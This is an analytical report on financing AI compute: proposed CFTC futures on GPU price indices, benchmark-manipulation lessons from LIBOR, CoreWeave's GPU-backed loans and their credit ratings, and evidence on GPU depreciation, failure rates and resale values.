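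The Hyperliquid Policy Center shares its name with a cryptocurrency exchange best known for perpetual contracts, which have no expiry date. The Center also favours reviewing contracts case by case under the existing rules. But it wants the CFTC to set standards for the indices themselves, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*. Any index that met the standards could settle a contract. The other safeguards in the filing include market surveillance, limits on positions and leverage, and disclosure of each index's method, according to EconoTimes.

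The Center's approach seems better for lenders, provided that the standards set numerical minimums. The CFTC has asked what minimum trading volume, frequency of trades and spread of contributors an index should have. Without such minimums, an exchange could pick whichever index provider was easiest to satisfy. Competing indices that met them might be useful, since a gap like the one in May would at least prompt someone to look for the error.

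Perpetual contracts would rely on an index more than dated futures do. They have no expiry date, so someone hedging a continuing cost would not have to replace a contract every month. Holders on one side make regular payments to the other, which keeps the contract's price close to the index. A distorted index could affect these payments throughout the contract's life, whereas a dated future settles only once, at the end.

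The Center offers electricity, natural gas at Henry Hub and Brent crude as models for benchmark design. However, compute has no equivalent of the grid operators that run power auctions and publish the prices in several US regions. Brent is a useful precedent for dealing with ageing chips in a benchmark, because its administrator has added new grades of oil as North Sea fields declined.

In the early 2000s, the CFTC penalised a series of US energy companies for reporting false natural gas trades to the publishers of price indices. Two GPU operators could also distort a compute price index by renting capacity to each other at an inflated price, so an index of completed deals needs policing too.

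Operators have the best evidence on most of these points, since their invoices show what customers paid. The CFTC asks whether an exchange should have to sign an information-sharing agreement with every marketplace and operator whose prices enter the index. Operators may resist such agreements because sharing invoices would reveal which customers got discounts.

Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two investors turned down deals in the sector. They doubted either that compute is interchangeable enough to trade as a commodity or that the shortage behind the demand for hedging will last. If the shortage ends, operators and their lenders would still need protection against falling rents, perhaps more than before, but a startup that earns fees from finding scarce chips for customers would have a harder time.

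### CME's complaint about Kalshi

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the "long review" when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). He has a point, because Kalshi is also a CFTC-regulated exchange and has to meet the same test. The difference is likely procedural. If Kalshi certified its own contracts, the CFTC did not have to make a decision before trading began, whereas CME apparently asked for one. Approval would give traders more confidence in the contracts, but it would also make the CFTC accountable for them.

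Kalshi's contracts are not necessarily safer either. Its usual contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a price finishing above a given level. If its GPU contracts work this way and the index is close to that level, moving the index by one cent could determine the whole payout. A one-cent move would change the value of a CME contract by only $7.30. Kalshi's market is smaller, though, which limits how much a manipulator could win.

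The complaint is also part of a wider dispute between CME and the CFTC. *CME, CFTC Vie For Win In Bitcoin Perpetuals Fight* (Keely, 2026) reports that CME has asked a federal judge to overturn the CFTC's approval of Kalshi's perpetual contracts on bitcoin, accusing the agency of "blindly assenting" to them. The agency replies that the decision has not harmed CME. CME is poorly placed to demand quick approval of another novel contract after accusing the CFTC of approving this one too easily.

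### How banks manipulated LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was for decades the main reference rate for loans and derivatives. Each working day, a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. In the late 2000s, the panel for the dollar rate had sixteen banks. The administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

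Many of the same banks held derivatives whose payouts depended on the result. Traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to move them up or down, and some made arrangements with other banks. During the financial crisis, banks also submitted low figures to look healthier than they were. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to US and British authorities, including $200 million to the CFTC.

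Throwing out the extremes did not stop this. Suppose the 16 estimates run from 2.00% to 2.15% in steps of 0.01 points, so that the middle eight average 2.075%. If the bank that submitted 2.05% submits 2.20% instead, the administrator discards that figure as too high, but 2.12% moves into the middle eight and the average rises to about 2.084%. Over three months, the difference is worth roughly $219,000 on a $10 billion position.

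An outlier filter in a GPU index can have the same weakness. If the cheapest operator posts an absurdly high price, the filter removes that price, and the average rises because it no longer includes the operator's usual low price.

The LIBOR cases also showed how hard manipulation can be to prosecute. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the bank's estimates were false. The bank might have been able to borrow at the rates it submitted. A GPU operator's advertised price would be even harder to call false if the operator would honour it, whatever its motive for choosing that price.

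A bank could submit a misleading LIBOR estimate without borrowing at that rate, whereas an operator with chips to rent loses business if it quotes a misleading price. But LIBOR became especially unreliable when banks nearly stopped lending to one another and had few real loans to base their estimates on. Operators with no chips left to rent are in a similar position.

US regulators and banks replaced dollar LIBOR with a rate that draws on more than $1 trillion of actual overnight loans a day. No GPU index is based on a comparable volume of transactions.

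### Which IOSCO principles a GPU index could meet

After the LIBOR scandal, IOSCO published 19 principles for financial benchmarks in 2013. They cover how an administrator governs an index, what data it uses, how it explains its method and who checks its work. The most relevant ones for GPU indices are these:

| Subject | What IOSCO asks for | Prospects for a GPU index |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Identify, disclose and manage them | Achievable if separate staff run the index and any trading business |
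| Sufficient data | Prices from an active market, anchored in deals between independent parties | Difficult, especially for an index of advertised prices |
| Method | Publish it and explain any important change | Easy |
| Ending an index | Have a written plan for when the market changes or disappears | Achievable, and urgent for ageing chips |
| Companies that submit prices | Give them a code of conduct | Possible if operators report deals directly |
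| Audit | Have an independent auditor review compliance, and keep records | Achievable at a cost |

The data principle allows an administrator to use offers, including advertised prices, on days with few trades, as long as a real market underlies the benchmark. Silicon Data could strengthen its case by comparing a sample of the prices it collects with customers' invoices. If operators usually receive the prices they advertise, a listing is a reasonable substitute for a trade. The comparison would have to include periods of shortage, when advertised and invoiced prices are most likely to differ.

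Ornn starts with completed trades, but it also brokers capacity, so it would need to show that the parties to those trades are independent of each other and of Ornn. Silicon Data does no brokering, according to Newcomer, but Li's role at Compute Exchange is also a conflict of interest. Disclosure and separate staff might satisfy IOSCO's principles in both cases, since they allow conflicts that an administrator manages properly.

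The code of conduct has little effect on an index that copies prices from public websites. The operators that post those prices have not agreed to submit anything, so the index provider can exclude a suspicious price but can't require an operator to explain it.

Compute Desk, the provider that already claims to comply, uses private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. These deals are closer than on-demand rents to the contracts that support a large loan. An auditor could confirm that Compute Desk had calculated an index correctly from the deals it received. But the auditor would need to see the operators' own books to find out whether they had left out their cheapest deals, and the IOSCO principles give it no right to inspect those books.

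## Credit ratings for loans secured on GPUs: CoreWeave

Large GPU loans are usually repaid from multi-year contracts with one or two customers, so lenders and rating agencies worry more about whether those customers will pay than about spot rents. In March 2026 the GPU cloud operator CoreWeave obtained what it describes as the first investment-grade rating for a loan secured on GPUs and a customer contract. Investment grade means BBB- or better on most agencies' scales and Baa3 or better on Moody's. CoreWeave's own ratings are below investment grade. The contract was with Meta, whose promise to pay is probably the main reason for the loan's rating.

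### How the loans work

CoreWeave borrows through delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs). The lenders commit the full amount at the start, and the borrower draws it in stages as equipment arrives, paying a small fee on the undrawn amount. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion loan signed in May, describes the terms in the most detail, although CoreWeave blacked out the customers' names and some of the figures.

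The borrower is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, a separate company that CoreWeave set up for this loan. It holds two customer contracts and the servers needed to fulfil them. The lenders have first claim on the servers, the contracts, the bank accounts and the shares in the company. If the borrower defaults, they can take over the company and keep collecting from its customers, which may be worth far more than selling the chips.

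The borrower can draw 71.42% of what it spends on equipment and installation, plus the loan's fees. For $100 million of spending, that is $71.42 million. If $10 million of the spending went on installation, which nobody can resell, the lenders have lent 79% of the hardware's cost.

Before drawing on the loan, the borrower must own the servers, or give the lenders first claim on them if a tax arrangement puts the servers in another party's name. The servers must be at the data centre or nearby. The halls that will house them must already have electricity, insurance, and power contracts that last as long as the customer's contract. The borrower also submits its purchase orders and a calculation of the revenue the new servers should bring in.

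Once the drawing period ends, the borrower repays part of the loan every month. Customers' payments go into an account that the borrower can use only in a fixed order:

1. Data-centre rent, power and other operating costs
2. Fees for the banks that administer the loan, lawyers and rating agencies
3. Interest
4. Scheduled repayments of the loan
5. A reserve that covers the next three months' interest and the next month's repayment
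6. A blocked account, if a serious breach has given the customer or the borrower the right to end a contract
7. Other costs, including CoreWeave's charge for managing the business
8. Payments to CoreWeave, if the borrower is not in default and has filled the reserve

Power bills are paid before interest because customers won't pay for servers that are switched off. CoreWeave's management charge is paid after the lenders, so a shortfall reduces that charge before it reduces payments to lenders.

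The main financial test compares the borrower's income with its debt payments over the previous three months:

*Debt service coverage ratio = (cash from customers − operating costs) ÷ (interest + scheduled repayments)*

CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) states that DDTL 4.0, the loan that reached investment grade, requires the ratio of cash left after operating costs to payments due to lenders to be at least 1.15 from mid-2027. A borrower that collects $150 million in a quarter, spends $30 million on operations and owes its lenders $100 million in payments due that quarter has a ratio of 1.20.

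### CoreWeave's loans from 2023 to 2026

CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in August 2023 from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone. The same two firms led a loan of up to $7.5 billion in May 2024, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024). By 2025 large banks were arranging the loans. According to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*, a $2.6 billion delayed draw term loan called DDTL 3.0 paid for equipment to serve OpenAI. Its interest rate was 4 percentage points over SOFR, the overnight rate that replaced dollar LIBOR.

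DDTL 3.0 soon needed changes because deliveries fell behind schedule. On 31 December 2025 the lenders signed CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026). According to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* (2026), an essay that recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt and shares, they reduced the cash the borrower had to hold in March and April 2026 to $100 million and postponed the first test of the coverage ratio to October 2027. They also allowed CoreWeave to make up any shortfall in the ratio with its own money, as often as it liked, until late October 2026. Lenders often make such concessions during construction, but they mean that a loan can run for two years before its coverage is tested.

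CoreWeave has since closed three more loans, and in early December 2026 it was marketing a fourth.

| Loan | Amount | Customers | Ratings | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.0, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 (Moody's), A (low) (DBRS) | 2.25 points |
| DDTL 5.0, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two large companies below investment grade | Ba2 (Moody's), BB+ (Fitch) | 4.50 points |
| DDTL 5.5, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies | Ba2 (Moody's), BB+ (Fitch) | 5.50 points |
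| New loan, December 2026 | $4.3 billion | Meta | Investment grade expected | 3.25 points offered |

DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5 have identical ratings, yet lenders charged a percentage point more for DDTL 5.5. CoreWeave said when it closed the deal that the customer contracts behind DDTL 5.5 last about three years on average, while the loan lasts about five. On the earlier loans, the contracts ran until the debt was due. Lenders may have charged more because CoreWeave might not find new customers in 2029, though borrowing may also have become more expensive across credit markets over the summer. Either way, a lender who priced the loan from its rating alone would have charged too little.

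The two Meta loans also differ in price, and the gap is wider than the difference in their margins. Banks offered the December loan at 98.5 to 99 cents on the dollar, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. A dollar of such a loan typically stays outstanding for about three years, so the discount adds 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to lenders' return. Lenders therefore wanted at least 1.3 points more than in March for a loan that depends on the same customer. Some of CoreWeave's own bonds were meanwhile trading below 75 cents, at a yield of 16.7%. The separate borrower evidently reassures lenders, but they still take CoreWeave's troubles into account.

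### How DDTL 4.0 reached investment grade

CoreWeave announced the ratings from Moody's and DBRS on 31 March 2026. The loan relies on contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). That is more than twice the $8.5 billion loan, but the money also has to cover electricity, rent and interest.

Moody's had rated CoreWeave Ba3 in May 2025, according to *CoreWeave gets Ba3 CFR from Moody’s, $1.5bn senior unsecured notes rated B1* (2025). The loan's A3 is six notches higher. For a loan to rate that far above the company behind it, the lenders must have a good chance of being paid even if the company fails. The DDTL 4.0 borrower is legally separate from CoreWeave, and if CoreWeave goes bankrupt, cash that would have gone to it stays in a blocked account.

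The credit quality of the customers explains DDTL 4.0's investment-grade rating better than the loan's limited guarantee does. CoreWeave guarantees its earlier DDTLs in full, but it guarantees DDTL 4.0 only against specified "bad acts" such as fraud or the misuse of collateral. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* argues that this narrow guarantee is why the loan could reach investment grade, which seems unlikely because a full guarantee would have given lenders an additional claim. Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* compares DDTL 4.0 with DDTL 5.0, which CoreWeave issued seven weeks later with the same lead banks and much the same structure. DDTL 5.0 has a full guarantee, but its customers are below investment grade, and Moody's rated it five notches lower.

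DBRS's published reasons, as quoted in *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, mainly concern whether the servers will stay available. Meta can deduct money if availability falls below agreed levels. DBRS considered those levels "highly achievable" and expected a coverage ratio of 1.20. It also found that, after deductions began, the borrower could withstand some further downtime before the ratio fell to 1.0.

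If the ratio really is 1.20, a fall of just over 4% in the borrower's income after operating costs would take it below the 1.15 minimum, and a fall of about 17% would leave too little to pay the lenders. Meta's ability to pay doesn't protect the lenders against deductions for poor service. Service could suffer if CoreWeave went bankrupt and the engineers who run the servers left, even though the borrower is legally separate. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* describes A (low) as the floor of investment grade, but that rating is three notches above the floor. The essay accepts the rating as correct for the lenders. It predicts that CoreWeave's shareholders and unsecured creditors would bear any losses first, because they would stop receiving cash from the borrower before it missed a payment.

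### What the agencies weigh

Rating agencies differ in how they treat a lender's recovery after a default. Moody's long-term ratings reflect both the chance of default and the loss that would follow, while DBRS's scale is an opinion on the chance of default. Suppose two GPU loans each have a 3% chance of default, and lenders would lose 20% of one and 70% of the other. The expected losses are 0.6% and 2.1%, which would count against the second loan at Moody's, but the two loans could have the same rating on a pure default scale. An investor who treats Moody's A3 and DBRS's A (low) as opinions on the same question is therefore reading too much into their agreement.

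Moody's rated CoreWeave's unsecured notes of May 2025 B1, one notch below the company's own rating, presumably because the GPU lenders have first claim on the best assets. Fitch rated both the notes and the company BB-, according to *Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included* (2025). It also gave the notes a recovery rating of RR4, which corresponds to noteholders getting back 31% to 50% of what they are owed after a default.

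Agencies also use different models for different kinds of debt. Data-centre owners often finance completed buildings by securitisation, in which investors buy bonds repaid from many tenants' rents. The owner usually expects to refinance those bonds after several years, so an agency pays close attention to the buildings' appraised value and how much debt they can support. DBRS analysed DDTL 4.0 more like a loan for a toll road or a power plant. The borrower has to repay such a loan from money earned under a contract, and the agency assesses how badly operations could go before the borrower missed a payment. This approach suits GPUs because they are unlikely to be worth much by the time an owner would want to refinance them.

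Contract terms can matter as much as the customer's rating. A highly rated customer that can leave after a year of delays offers less protection than a weaker one that must pay regardless. The operator's record also matters because customers pay for working servers, and CoreWeave became a public company only in March 2025. In 2025 Fitch counted it as a strength that CoreWeave bought equipment only after a customer had signed a contract. On DDTL 5.5, CoreWeave still has a contract before it spends, but the contract no longer covers the debt's full term. This makes the type of chip more important, because lenders need new customers to want it three years later.

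Customers' ratings can become out of date too. The rating agency KBRA found that six of seven large AI companies still had modest debt after counting leases, but that their contractual commitments were growing fast enough to reduce their financial flexibility. It recommends analysing fixed obligations, capacity commitments and contingent support separately, because they fall due in different circumstances. A take-or-pay compute contract that the customer cannot cancel is a fixed obligation, while a guarantee is contingent support, because the guarantor pays only if someone calls on it.

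Several ratings can also depend on one customer. DDTL 4.0, the December loan and the Hyperion bonds described below all depend on Meta, so an insurer that holds all three rated investments has a single large exposure to Meta.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The financing of Hyperion, Meta's data-centre campus in Louisiana, was the first complicated data-centre deal to get a bond rating, according to The Information. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the company created to finance it. That company, not Meta, raised nearly $30 billion in debt and equity.

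Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and can renew, but the bonds run until 2049. A four-year lease alone would be poor security for such long-term debt, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below its rating of Meta at the time.

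In a hypothetical case, the agreed amount is $20 billion and the campus is worth $13 billion when Meta leaves. Meta owes the $7 billion difference, if the cap allows it. If an appraiser values the campus at $16 billion instead, Meta owes only $4 billion, so the bondholders need an appraiser whom Meta can't influence. They would also have to trust the valuation of a huge building that was designed for one tenant and has few comparable sales.

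Meta's promise to CoreWeave's lenders is weaker than its promise to Hyperion's bondholders, because Meta has agreed to pay only for servers that work and hasn't guaranteed a resale price for used GPUs. The Hyperion bonds also finance buildings, power and cooling, which should outlast several generations of chips. The Hyperion rating should follow Meta's closely, while the rating of CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 loan should also depend on CoreWeave's performance.

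### What lenders check after closing

For DDTL 5.0, CoreWeave agreed to supply standard reports on operations and on construction and installation, as well as compliance certificates signed by a senior financial officer. These all come from the borrower's side, so the bank accounts that should receive customers' payments provide more independent evidence. The lenders' agent can take control of those accounts. Because the bank also reports to the lenders, a borrower can't overstate its balance the way it could overstate revenue in its own reports.

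The coverage ratio uses these cash receipts, so it is hard to fake, but it is not always informative. It covers the previous three months, so the latest ratio may not change if a customer stops paying today. If a customer paid a year in advance, the ratio would look excellent for one quarter and then fall. The agreement also lets CoreWeave contribute cash that counts as income for the test. To know whether the servers earn enough to repay the loan, lenders need to see the ratio without these contributions.

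The value of the chips gets less independent scrutiny. Under the agreement, the borrower calculates their depreciation "in good faith", using a straight line over six years. After three years, chips that cost $100 million would have a depreciated value of $50 million, whatever buyers would pay for them. An appraiser could estimate an ordinary sale price and the lower price in a forced sale, though an appraisal made at closing would soon be out of date.

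DDTL 5.0 also has an approved technical advisor, whose name CoreWeave redacted. In project finance, lenders usually have an independent engineer inspect the site, compare deliveries with purchase orders, and confirm that the equipment has passed its acceptance tests. The engineer can certify that 10,000 servers are installed and have enough power and cooling, but not that a customer will still want them in 2030. The borrower normally pays the engineer's fees, so lenders should insist on choosing the engineer.

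Under DDTL 5.0, the rating agencies' fees also come out of customer payments, before the lenders' interest. The agreement recognises Moody's, Fitch, S&P, DBRS and any other US-registered agency that the lenders approve. Each agency must also have the approval of the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, a condition that is useful mainly to insurers.

The interest-rate terms let the parties replace SOFR if its regulator announces that the rate is no longer representative or no longer complies with the IOSCO principles. A lender that tied collateral requirements to an H100 index would want the same right to replace that index.

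### A worked loan

Suppose an operator borrows $70 million against $100 million of GPUs and repays $14 million at the end of each year for five years. The chips' resale value falls by 35% a year. After *t* years:

*Loan-to-value = 70 × (1 − t/5) ÷ (100 × 0.65^t)*

The last column of the table shows what the lender would lose if the customer stopped paying just after that year's repayment and the lender sold the chips. This assumes that a hurried sale and its costs take 20% off the resale value.

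| End of year | Loan owed | Resale value | Loan-to-value | Loss after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56 million | $65.0 million | 86% | $4.0 million |
| 2 | $42 million | $42.3 million | 99% | $8.2 million |
| 3 | $28 million | $27.5 million | 102% | $6.0 million |
| 4 | $14 million | $17.9 million | 78% | None |

The loan starts at 70% of the chips' value but exceeds their full value by the third year, even though the operator has made every payment. During the middle years, the lender therefore depends on the customer's contract for full repayment. The borrower's straight-line depreciation would hide this shortfall, since it puts loan-to-value at 56% after three years.

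Suppose the chance of default is 3% in each of the first four years. The possible losses add up to $18.2 million, so the expected loss is 3% of that, or about $550,000. The balance outstanding averages $42 million over the five years, so the lender needs about 0.26% a year to cover the expected loss.

But if customers default mainly when demand for compute collapses, the chips might sell for half as much. The possible losses then add up to $79 million, the expected loss rises to $2.4 million, and the lender needs about 1.1% a year. With a customer as strong as Meta, whose chance of default might be 0.2% a year, the lender needs less than 0.1% even at this lower resale price.

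Those last two figures differ by about one percentage point, while the margins on DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0 differ by 2.25 points. The example is too simple to prove that lenders overcharged on DDTL 5.0, because lenders also want compensation for not knowing the true default rate or resale price. The invented 3% leaves out that uncertainty.

A lender may not have to sell the chips if the operator can find another customer. Suppose the $100 million bought 2,500 GPUs and the customer's contract for them ends after three years, as a typical contract behind DDTL 5.5 might. The operator still owes $28 million. At 9% interest, the next year's payments come to $16.5 million, so each chip has to earn about $0.75 an hour above its operating costs to cover them.

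MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog* reports that, according to CoreWeave's finance chief, the company was re-renting its older chips in late 2026 at prices 30% to 50% above those in the original contracts. He estimated that about 130,000 GPUs would become available in 2027 and could bring in roughly $4 billion a year. That works out to about $3.50 per chip-hour, compared with $2.64 for Silicon Data's H100 index in late May. Rents may have risen since then, or CoreWeave's price may include networking and software that the index leaves out. A lender counting on renewals should find out which explains the gap, because the $4 billion is the borrower's own estimate.

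The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast the chips lose value. If their resale price fell by 20% a year instead of 35%, the loan would never exceed 70% of their value, and the lender would recover the full debt even in a hurried sale.

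## How long GPUs keep their value and how well they are run

Whether a GPU loses 20% or 35% of its resale value each year can decide whether a lender recovers its money, and the published evidence doesn't settle which is closer. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "useful life", which people use for different things:

- *Accounting life* is the number of years over which an owner spreads a chip's cost in its accounts.
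- *Physical life* is how long the chip works.
- *Economic life* is how long the chip earns more than it costs to run.
- *Resale value* is what a buyer would pay for the chip at a given age.

Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from the late 2010s, shows that a GPU can keep working after it has lost most of its value. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s and ran it for a year. An owner depreciating the chips over six years would by then have written most of them down to zero. They were worth running only where electricity was cheap, and by March 2026 they cost about $60 each.

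### Accounting lives

Suppose an operator buys $100 million of chips and expects them to be worth nothing at the end of their useful life. Its accounts show an annual expense of $16.7 million if it spreads the cost over six years, or $33.3 million over three. If the chips bring in $40 million a year after running costs, the operator reports an annual profit of $23.3 million on the six-year schedule and $6.7 million on the three-year one. Its cash flow is the same either way, so the choice matters little to a lender that tests cash flow, but it does matter to a shareholder who values the company on its profits.

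In the early 2020s Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet went from depreciating their computing equipment over three or four years to depreciating it over six, according to theCUBE Research. Amazon has since gone back to five years for some of its equipment.

| Company | Accounting life for servers | Last known change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for the rest | Shortened from six in January 2025 |
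| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Extended from five in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Up to six years | Extended from four in mid-2022 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Extended from four in 2023 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | In use since 2023 |

Amazon attributes its change to faster technology development, particularly in AI, in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. Amazon also retired some servers early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta's extension cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income, according to Feeley (2026) in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Both companies may be right about their own equipment, because Amazon's cloud customers can switch to newer chips, while Meta can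 move its old ones to lighter work.

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects more to depreciating GPUs by the same amount every year than to spreading their cost over six years. He models an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, and that customers rent 70% of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year and about $12,000 in its sixth, but depreciation is $6,667 in both years. Profits therefore look best while chips are new. When a company adds chips quickly, most of its fleet is new, and Zeoli estimates that depreciation equals 31% of the fleet's net cash at 50% annual growth and 40% at zero growth. An investor who expects today's margins to last is therefore also assuming that the fleet will keep growing at its current rate.

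### Burry's criticism and the market in 2026

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, criticized these schedules in November 2025, arguing that companies actually replace such hardware every two to three years. He estimated that the big cloud companies would therefore understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Zonebourse's *Big Tech maquille-t-elle la facture de l'IA ?* (2026) reports his estimate that, by 2028, this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

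Nvidia replied that its customers choose useful lives of four to six years for its chips based on how long the chips have lasted and how heavily they use them, according to the National Law Review. Alphabet's head of infrastructure had said in October 2025 that the company was fully using its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive.

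Rents in 2026 have mostly contradicted Burry's warning. They rose for the H100 and held up for the A100, the model before it. Amazon rented out A100s for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later they rent for $1.02 to $1.58, by Zeoli's figures. That is a fall of about 18% a year, which probably overstates the decline because Amazon's list prices tend to be higher than the rest of the market's. Since an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, a six-year-old one still earns roughly three times its running costs. In August CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier, although Meta owns many H100s and so has an interest in their value. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, concludes from what customers pay for older chips that Burry appears to have been wrong.

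Burry replies that rents reflect a shortage of memory and electricity, which will pass. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble* reports that he compares the market to computer leasing in 1968. At that time, leasing companies wrote off IBM mainframes over eight years, while IBM wrote them off over four. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM brought out its next range, and by 1970 the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80%.

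The two sides also mean different things by economic life. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. If the rent on Zeoli's H100 fell to $2.00 an hour, the chip would bring in about $12,300 a year. Running costs, depreciation and a 10% return on the purchase price come to $13,100, so Brightman would call it obsolete. But its owner would still have $9,800 a year left after running costs, and so would do better to keep it running.

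Brightman's test is the right one for deciding whether to buy a chip. Zeoli's 2023 buyer recovered the $40,000 in about 17 months, at rents no longer available. A buyer who paid the same price and earned $2.35 an hour, the rate for a one-year contract in March 2026, would collect $36,000 in three years and $72,000 in six. This buyer would lose money if the chip lasted only three years, though the 2023 buyer would hardly have been hurt. Burry's estimate of two to three years looks too short for chips bought before 2024. Whether it is too short for those bought since depends on rents after the shortage, which are still unknown.

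### How often GPUs fail

The best published figures on GPU replacement come from Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analyzed its system logs, job records and monitoring data in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
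| Replacements per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| Average utilisation | 51% | 41% |
| Server availability | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Two replacements are too few to estimate the replacement rate precisely, and are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's H100s are also unusual in being packaged with an Nvidia processor, and they were used less heavily than a commercial operator would want.

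A much higher figure, 9% a year, comes from misreading Meta's Llama 3 paper. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 148 unplanned interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. As Zeoli points out, these were only interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 serious errors but needed only four replacements. Interruptions still cost an operator money if its customer deducts payment for downtime.

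Older machines also suggest that GPUs can physically last for many years. GPUs in France's Jean Zay supercomputer are busy 85% to 94% of the time for five or six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). There is less evidence on the H100, which went on sale in late 2022. Delta's data on it covers five months, during which its memory produced uncorrectable errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100's. Even so, a failure rate of 3% a year would cost a lender far less than the yearly fall in resale price.

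A chip that still works can become obsolete when new software stops supporting it. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of its CUDA programming software in August 2025, about eight years after launch.

### Resale prices by age

Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for the V100 and the 40-gigabyte A100 and fitted a curve to each:

*Price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)*

Here *t* is the number of months since release, τ sets how long the decline takes, and β sets its shape. If β were 1, the price would fall by the same percentage every year. They found 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, which means that prices fall slowly at first and then much faster. The curves give these shares of the launch price:

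| Years since release | V100 | A100 (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 92% |
| 4 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 7% | 13% |

The figures are weakest for the first three or four years. Big data centres are still using the chips then, so there are no bulk resale prices and the curve is largely guesswork. The prices also come from eBay listings, and a lender selling 10,000 repossessed chips couldn't expect to get those prices.

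Age here runs from the model's release, so a lender who counts from the purchase date can overvalue the chips. Suppose the $100 million of chips behind the $70 million loan in the earlier example were V100s that the operator bought two years after release. After three years, the operator owes $28 million, and the chips, now five years past release, are worth about $22 million on the V100 curve. If the operator had bought them at release, they would be worth $61 million after three years.

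The 2026 shortage didn't raise the price of every old chip. Cao and colleagues paid $215 for a V100 in May 2024 and $170 two months later, and the price has since dropped to between $50 and $60. A used H100 still cost $18,500 in March 2026, somewhat more than half the price of a new one in 2024. The V100 did lose value quickly, as Burry describes, but later in its life than he suggests.

Operators, brokers and Nvidia have better data than the public. The public can see the useful lives companies assume in their accounts, advertised rents, eBay listings and logs from a few research computers. Operators know the age, workload and repair history of every chip they own. Brokers know what buyers pay for used chips in bulk, and Nvidia knows how many of each model it has shipped and how many came back under warranty. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, tried to reconstruct Meta's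 fleet from public information in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). He chose Meta partly because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. He argues that old chips can still work without the accounting being right or the investment being profitable, and that investors need the data to test each separately.

### Guarantees and insurance on resale value

A lender can pass the risk of a low resale price to someone else. The Federal Reserve has found that chipmakers often guarantee the residual value of GPUs that secure loans, and Meta gave a similar guarantee on its Hyperion buildings. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, until 2032, capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That agreement protects rental income while the chips are running but does not guarantee a minimum resale price.

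Residual value insurance, which is well established for aircraft and vehicles, works like Meta's guarantee, except that an insurer pays the shortfall. The insurer normally requires the owner to maintain the equipment and return it in a specified condition.

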